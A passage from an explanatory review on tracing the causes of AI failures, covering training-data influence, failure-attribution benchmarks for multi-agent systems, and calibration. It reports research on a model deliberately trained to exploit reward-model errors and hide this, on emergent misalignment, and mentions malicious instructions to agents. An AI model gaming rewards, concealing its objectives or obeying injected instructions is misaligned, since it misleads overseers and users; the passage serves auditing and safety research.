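Nobody has yet traced the whole path from bad car advice to a suggestion to rob a bank. Wang and colleagues say they have a limited understanding of how the features relate to behaviour, and that improving it may require work on circuits. Their case was also unusually easy, because they already knew about the misbehaviour, could reproduce it, and had the network from before and after a short period of fine-tuning. By contrast, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not run the main model.

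### When several mechanisms fit

Even a thorough set of experiments may not single out one mechanism. Suppose a network turns on a light when exactly one of two switches is on. It might check that at least one switch is on and that they aren't both on. Or it might check separately for two cases, only the first switch being on and only the second being on. The two methods give the same output for every setting of the switches.

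*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that looking inside a network often doesn't settle which mechanism produces its behaviour. Several circuits could reproduce the behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed tests that compare their internal steps with the network's under intervention, and one algorithm could fit different parts of the same network. An investigator who finds a mechanism that passes these tests therefore can't assume that it is the only one.

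A pragmatic reply is that if an explanation correctly predicts what the network will do and how to change it, it may not matter that another explanation would work equally well. This is often true when the goal is a repair, provided the rival explanations point to the same one, but the two explanations of EchoLeak did not.

Another reply is to require an explanation to pass several kinds of test, which should reduce the number that survive. Investigators can also look for inputs on which the surviving explanations make different predictions. If they find none, they can limit their claim to what the explanations have in common. The Sacramento test, for instance, is good evidence that the "Texas" features influenced the answer, even if researchers disagree about the algorithm that used them.

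### Attribution to training data

Investigators may also want to know which training examples produced a behaviour. The *influence* of an example is the difference it makes to the trained network's output:

influence of example i = output after training on everything − output after training on everything except i

The reference test for a training example's effect is to remove the example and train the network again. This quickly becomes impractical. Testing each of the 6,000 examples in one of OpenAI's sets of bad advice would take 6,000 training runs, and testing every pair would take about 18 million.

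Researchers therefore estimate influence without retraining. They give each example a weight, which is 1 if training uses it and 0 if it doesn't, and calculate how the output would respond to a tiny change in that weight. Let gi be this slope for example i. The estimated effect of removing a set of examples is then:

predicted change in output ≈ −(sum of gi over the removed examples)

To check such estimates, researchers retrain the network many times, each time without a different random set of examples, and compare the actual changes with the predicted ones. The correlation between the two is called the *linear datamodeling score*, and a perfect score is 1.

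*MAGIC* (2025), which has some of the best results so far, calculates the slopes exactly by working back through the whole training run. It scored close to 1 when researchers removed 1 per cent of the examples, while older methods often scored below 0.4. *Bergson* (2026) had similar scores in a separate test with 400 retrainings of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. There is no comparable check on today's largest models because retraining one 400 times would be too expensive.

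The score for MAGIC fell when researchers removed 20 per cent of the data. A straight-line estimate works for small changes and gets worse as the change grows. For example, if two documents teach a network the same thing, removing either one may change almost nothing, so the slope for each is close to zero. The estimate then predicts almost no effect from removing both, though the network might lose that knowledge entirely. The same problem arises when an AI agent has two malicious instructions.

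The high scores also apply only to a single training run. *MathaMAGICal* (2026), which uses this method, explains that it holds the network's random starting weights and the order of the examples fixed. With a different random seed, other examples might matter more. The method also requires the training to be smooth, so that a small change in an example's weight has a correspondingly small effect. Its accuracy therefore depends on how the developers trained the network.

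The difference is like that between studying a single heat wave and studying heat waves in general. Someone investigating why a particular network misbehaves needs to know the data's influence in the training run that produced it. A developer deciding which data to leave out of the next network needs to know what would usually happen, and so has to test several seeds.

Vetter and colleagues tried to trace emergent misalignment to the text networks first learn from. They searched one million web documents for likely sources of the features that controlled the misalignment and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful behaviour. This supports the idea that networks pick up unpleasant characters from ordinary text. To confirm that the stories created the features, researchers would have to train a network from scratch without those stories.

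## Tests in which the true cause is known

Unlike weather forecasters, investigators of a real failure may never learn whether they were right. To find out how far to trust them, someone has to test their methods on failures with known causes.

Researchers obtain failures with known causes either by planting a fault or by asking experts to label the causes of natural failures and treating those labels as correct. Climate scientists did something similar to planting a fault when they fitted curves to simulated weather whose true extremes they could calculate. Most of the recent tests use AI agents, which fail often, leave logs and cost little to rerun.

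### Failures labelled by experts

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent AI systems. A program had generated 126 of the systems, and people had designed the other, Magentic-One. They called the collection Who&When. The test is to identify the agent responsible for each failure and the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

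Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs. They were unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their labels and discussed those until they agreed. But they only read the logs, and didn't correct the step they blamed and re-run the system. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) objects that labels made this way can't distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanies failure. A score on Who&When therefore measures agreement with experts who may be wrong.

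Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to a *judge*, an AI model that reads a log and names the cause. They used GPT-4o as the judge and tried three methods. The table averages their results over both kinds of system, and over tests where the judge was and wasn't given the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Show the judge the whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
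| Show one step at a time until the judge finds a mistake | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Ask which half contains the mistake, then repeat | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Guess at random | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The two best scores, 53.5 and 14.2 per cent, come from different methods, and the second is barely better than guessing. All three methods almost never found the right step in the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps. Across the logs as a whole, all three correctly identified which of Magentic-One's agents was most often to blame, though they were wrong about many individual failures.

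### Better scores in 2026

By August 2026 the best score for finding the step in the generated systems was 55 per cent. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports this result for a method that uses a graph of influences within the run, with Claude Opus 5 as the judge. The paper also includes a test of Opus 5 with plain step-by-step prompting, which helps to separate the method's effect from the newer model's.

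| Judge, without the answer to the task | Right step, generated systems | Right step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, step by step (2025) | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Opus 5, step by step | 42.4% | 25.9% |
| Opus 5 with influence graphs | 55.2% | 29.3% |

Most of the improvement seems to come from the newer model. For Magentic-One, the graphs added only 3.4 percentage points, or two logs out of 58. CHIEF, another graph method (*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, 2026), found the right step in these logs equally often and the right agent more often.

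With so few logs, small changes to a test can also change the rankings. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), GPT-4o found the right step in 17 per cent of the Magentic-One logs, about twice its best score in the original study. A crude rule that looked for error messages, repetition and drift from the task did just as well.

Better records help too. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduced TraceElephant, a benchmark that gives the judge a full record of the run. Other researchers cite the paper as showing that complete records can substantially improve accuracy.

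### What a model holds but doesn't state

A judge might name the wrong step even though its activations contain information about the right one. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven small open models, from 0.5 to 7 billion weights.

They fed each log through a model and saved its activations at the end of every step. They used a training set of logs to fit a *linear probe*, a simple formula that scores each step from its activations, so that the labelled mistakes scored higher than other steps. On new logs, they took the highest-scoring step as the probe's answer. Judging by the percentages, there were 63 new logs from generated systems and 28 from Magentic-One.

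| Right step | Best of three prompting methods | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Generated systems, range over seven models | 11–24% | 37–48% |
| Magentic-One, range over seven models | 4–18% | 18–29% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain more information about failures than their answers reveal. But the comparison favours the probe, because it learned from labelled examples and the prompted models did not. The probe might have learned what a mistaken step usually looks like, even if the model's activations don't represent what caused the failure. In models of this kind, the activations at a given step also contain nothing about later steps, so the probe can't use a step's consequences to score it. A classifier trained on the same labels but given only the words of each step would be a fairer comparison.

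They also tried to get the information into the models' answers. They identified attention heads that attended most to the mistaken step and others that strongly influenced the answer, then used the first group's vote to adjust the second group's output. This *grafting* beat the best prompting method at finding the step in all 14 combinations of model and type of system. For Qwen 7B on the generated systems, the score rose from 14 to 30 per cent. So the heads' vote was right more often than the stated answer. But they had used labels to choose those heads, so this result doesn't fully resolve the objection either.

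The same work includes larger commercial models that received only prompts. Claude Opus 4.8 found the step in 11 of the 28 Magentic-One logs (39 per cent), compared with 29 per cent for influence graphs. With so few logs, its true rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 60 per cent.

### When several answers are right

A benchmark with one accepted answer per failure will count some reasonable answers as wrong. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to mark every step that contributed to the failure in each of 289 logs. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16 per cent, two marked 28 per cent, and only one marked the other 56 per cent. Some disagreements came from different ideas of a correct run. For example, if the agents start by writing code, an expert who expects them to search the web first will see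 a mistake, while an expert who accepts starting with code will not.

If two steps in every log are equally defensible but the benchmark accepts only one, a judge that picks between them at random will score 50 per cent. With three such steps, it will score 33 per cent.

In and colleagues instead asked each judge several times and compared its ranking of the steps with the experts' ranking, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the Magentic-One logs, where a random ranking scored 0.13, and 0.79 on the generated systems, where a random ranking scored 0.31. They conclude that earlier scores were low because the benchmarks assumed a single cause, not because of the models.

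That goes beyond their evidence. A ranking score of 0.44 can't be compared with an accuracy of 14 per cent, and a step that only one expert marked may be that expert's mistake. Experts who can mark as many steps as they like will also disagree more than experts who must choose one. Their results do show that part of a judge's apparent error can come from the labels.

Some researchers avoid the ambiguity with a convention. *HPFA* (2026), like Who&When, attributes the failure to the earliest step whose repair could have saved the run and treats later ones as its consequences. *ReplayRCA* (2026) accepts any diagnosis that leads to a working repair when the run is replayed, even if it misses the earliest cause. So in Shah's example, a diagnosis that led to blocking the refund could count as good, although the agent had gone wrong a step earlier. Such a diagnosis helps someone who wants to stop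 refunds, but is less useful to someone who wants to know why the agent decided to pay them.

Neither convention works for duplicate causes, such as two malicious instructions that are each enough to make an agent fail. Under the definition in Who&When, such a run may have no decisive error. The food-delivery company's system described by Jiang and colleagues has the label "multi-cause or unknown" for cases like this. Where feasible, the system re-runs the failure while changing the model, the instructions and the tools separately, and it applies the label if that doesn't isolate a cause.

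### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Planting a fault gives a better-founded label for the cause of a failure than reading a log does. Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 failures made this way. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset's designers inserted one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed.

Even these labels can be wrong if chance affects the rest of the run. Suppose one run in ten would fail when resumed from the middle, even with nothing changed. If researchers planted one harmless error in each of 100 runs, about 10 runs would fail anyway, and the errors in those runs would look decisive. Controlled re-runs would expose most of these false labels.

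A more serious problem is that planted errors can be easy to recognise. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier that uses only the words of a single step. In 311 runs of one agent system from Who&When Pro, it found the planted error every time, while GPT-4.1 found it in 59 per cent of runs. In 3,276 runs of another system, the classifier was right 95 per cent of the time.

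In 310 of the first system's 311 runs, the agent gave written reasoning up to the planted error and none after it, which also gave away the error's location. Models trained on these labels scored almost 100 per cent. When Xu and Gao filled the empty steps with plausible reasoning, those models lost between 31 and 99 percentage points, while the judges without such training lost at most 9. The trained models had learned to find where the reasoning stopped, which would be useless in a real investigation.

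Xu and Gao also compared planted and natural failures in AFTraj, a benchmark that contains both.

| Method | Right step, 108 planted errors | Right step, 55 natural failures |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier using the words of one step | 66% | 20% |
| Probe inside Qwen3-8B | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 48% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, prompted | 64% | 55% |

The two methods that learned from labelled examples did far worse on natural failures than on planted ones, while the prompted judges' performance changed much less. The tasks may explain part of the difference, since every coding failure in the test was planted and most of the natural failures came from other work. Among failures from one type of task, the gap for the probe shrank to 8.5 points, which could be chance. But in a larger sample of such failures, a classifier given the words of each step did better on planted errors than one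 given only the step's position, length and format, and no better on natural errors, so the wording did help to identify planted errors.

Planted errors also cover fewer kinds of cause. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) started with 100 natural failures and dropped 12 because the agent's behaviour had not caused them. A benchmark made by inserting mistakes into an agent's steps contains no such cases, so it can't show whether a judge would wrongly blame the agent for a broken tool. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) leaves out planted faults from which the agent recovered, because there is no failure to explain. That is sensible, but it leaves only the faults that did most harm.

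### A search for a hidden flaw

Researchers can also plant a flaw in a model's training and see whether investigators find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues used invented documents to teach a model about supposed errors in the scoring systems that developers use during training. One was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors and to avoid admitting it. The model went on to exploit others that its training had never rewarded.

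Four teams had three days to find the flaw, without knowing in advance what it was. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and they found it using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to provoke the behaviour. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find the flaw.

This suggests that access matters a great deal, but only one team had restricted access, and it may have been less lucky or less skilled than the others. The search was also easier than many real ones would be, because the training data contained documents describing the errors the model exploited. If a flaw arises by accident, as the flattery in GPT-4o did, there may be no such documents.

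### Cloud faults and plausible stories

Engineers who run large cloud services have a similar problem, because a fault in one component can cause alarms in many others. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tested six open language models on 300 faults with known causes in two such systems. The researchers gave the models the alarms and information about how the components were connected, and asked for three ranked explanations. A correct explanation had to name both the faulty component and the type of fault.

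| System | Best model, first explanation right | Guessing | Best model, one of three right | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroSS, 24 components | 31% | 2% | 36% | 6% |
| Online Boutique, 60 components | 3.5% | 0.1% | 8.8% | 0.4% |

Letting the models investigate step by step with tools helped little and made small models much worse. The models were worse at locating faults without numerical measurements, and worse at identifying their type without logs. But removing the records of calls between components often improved the results, apparently because the models had concentrated on those calls and overlooked other connections.

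Riddell and colleagues also asked each model to explain how the fault had spread. In one set of runs, Llama 3.3 gave at least one real path between components in 78 per cent of cases, but a correct explanation in only 29 per cent. The existence of a path is therefore weak evidence that the fault spread along it.

Riddell and colleagues used GPT-5 to look for 16 kinds of reasoning error in 3,073 of the runs. When a model fixed on one explanation too early, or failed to revise a claim that later evidence contradicted, it was at least 45 per cent less likely to be right. Hard cases may produce both bad reasoning and wrong answers, so this doesn't prove that one caused the other. Relying on weak evidence was associated with more correct answers. They attribute this to the requirement to give three explanations, since a model whose first explanation was right still had to come up with two more.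 The tests used only open models and cases with a single fault, and stronger models might do considerably better.

### Comparing stated probabilities with hit rates

A hit rate shows how often a method is right. Someone relying on a single finding also needs to know whether its stated probability is accurate. A method is *calibrated* if the findings it gives a probability of 80 per cent are right 80 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Machine-learning researchers call this probability "confidence", but in the IPCC's terms it is a likelihood.

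The table is illustrative. It shows 100 invented findings by an investigator whose answers were later checked against known causes.

| Stated probability | Findings | Correct | Hit rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 30 | 75% | 20 points |
| 75% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 10 points |
| 55% | 20 | 11 | 55% | None |

This investigator is overconfident, most of all when most certain. A reader who sees "95 per cent" from the same source should treat it as about 75. The usual summary, which *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) defines, is the *expected calibration error*, the average gap weighted by the number of findings in each row:

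expected calibration error = 0.4 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 12 points

Small samples limit what such a table can show. The first gap is too large to be due to chance, but an investigator with a true hit rate of 75 per cent could easily get only 26 out of 40 right. Estimating a hit rate near 90 per cent to within 2.5 points takes about 550 findings, three times the number of logs in Who&When.

Probabilities can also have a low calibration error without being useful. *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026) describes a language model that gave every prediction about a patient a probability of 93.7 per cent, although only 68.3 per cent of the predictions were right. If it had said 68.3 per cent every time, its calibration error would have been zero, but doctors still couldn't have told which predictions to trust.

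Few published studies measure the calibration of attributions. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) does so using simulated oilfields. Its program decided whether odd sensor readings came from a fault, the weather or an attack, with a calibration error of 2 to 6 points. Recalibrating its probabilities improved calibration at one site but worsened it at the other two. The program also labelled about 16 per cent of faults as attacks, a potentially serious error that good average calibration didn't prevent.

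For AI agents, the main results on Who&When and its successors are hit rates, which do not measure calibration. *RecordRoute* (2026) mentions an alternative by Feng and colleagues, conformal attribution, which identifies a set of suspect steps rather than one. Methods of this type size the set to contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90 per cent. The guarantee holds only if new failures resemble those in the calibration sample.

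Planted faults may not meet that condition. Someone who calibrated the probe in Xu and Gao's test on planted errors alone would give its answers a probability of about 78 per cent, but it was right for only 31 per cent of the natural failures. Developers who want to use such a probability in real incidents should therefore check it on natural failures from the same kind of work, even though the labels for those failures are less certain.
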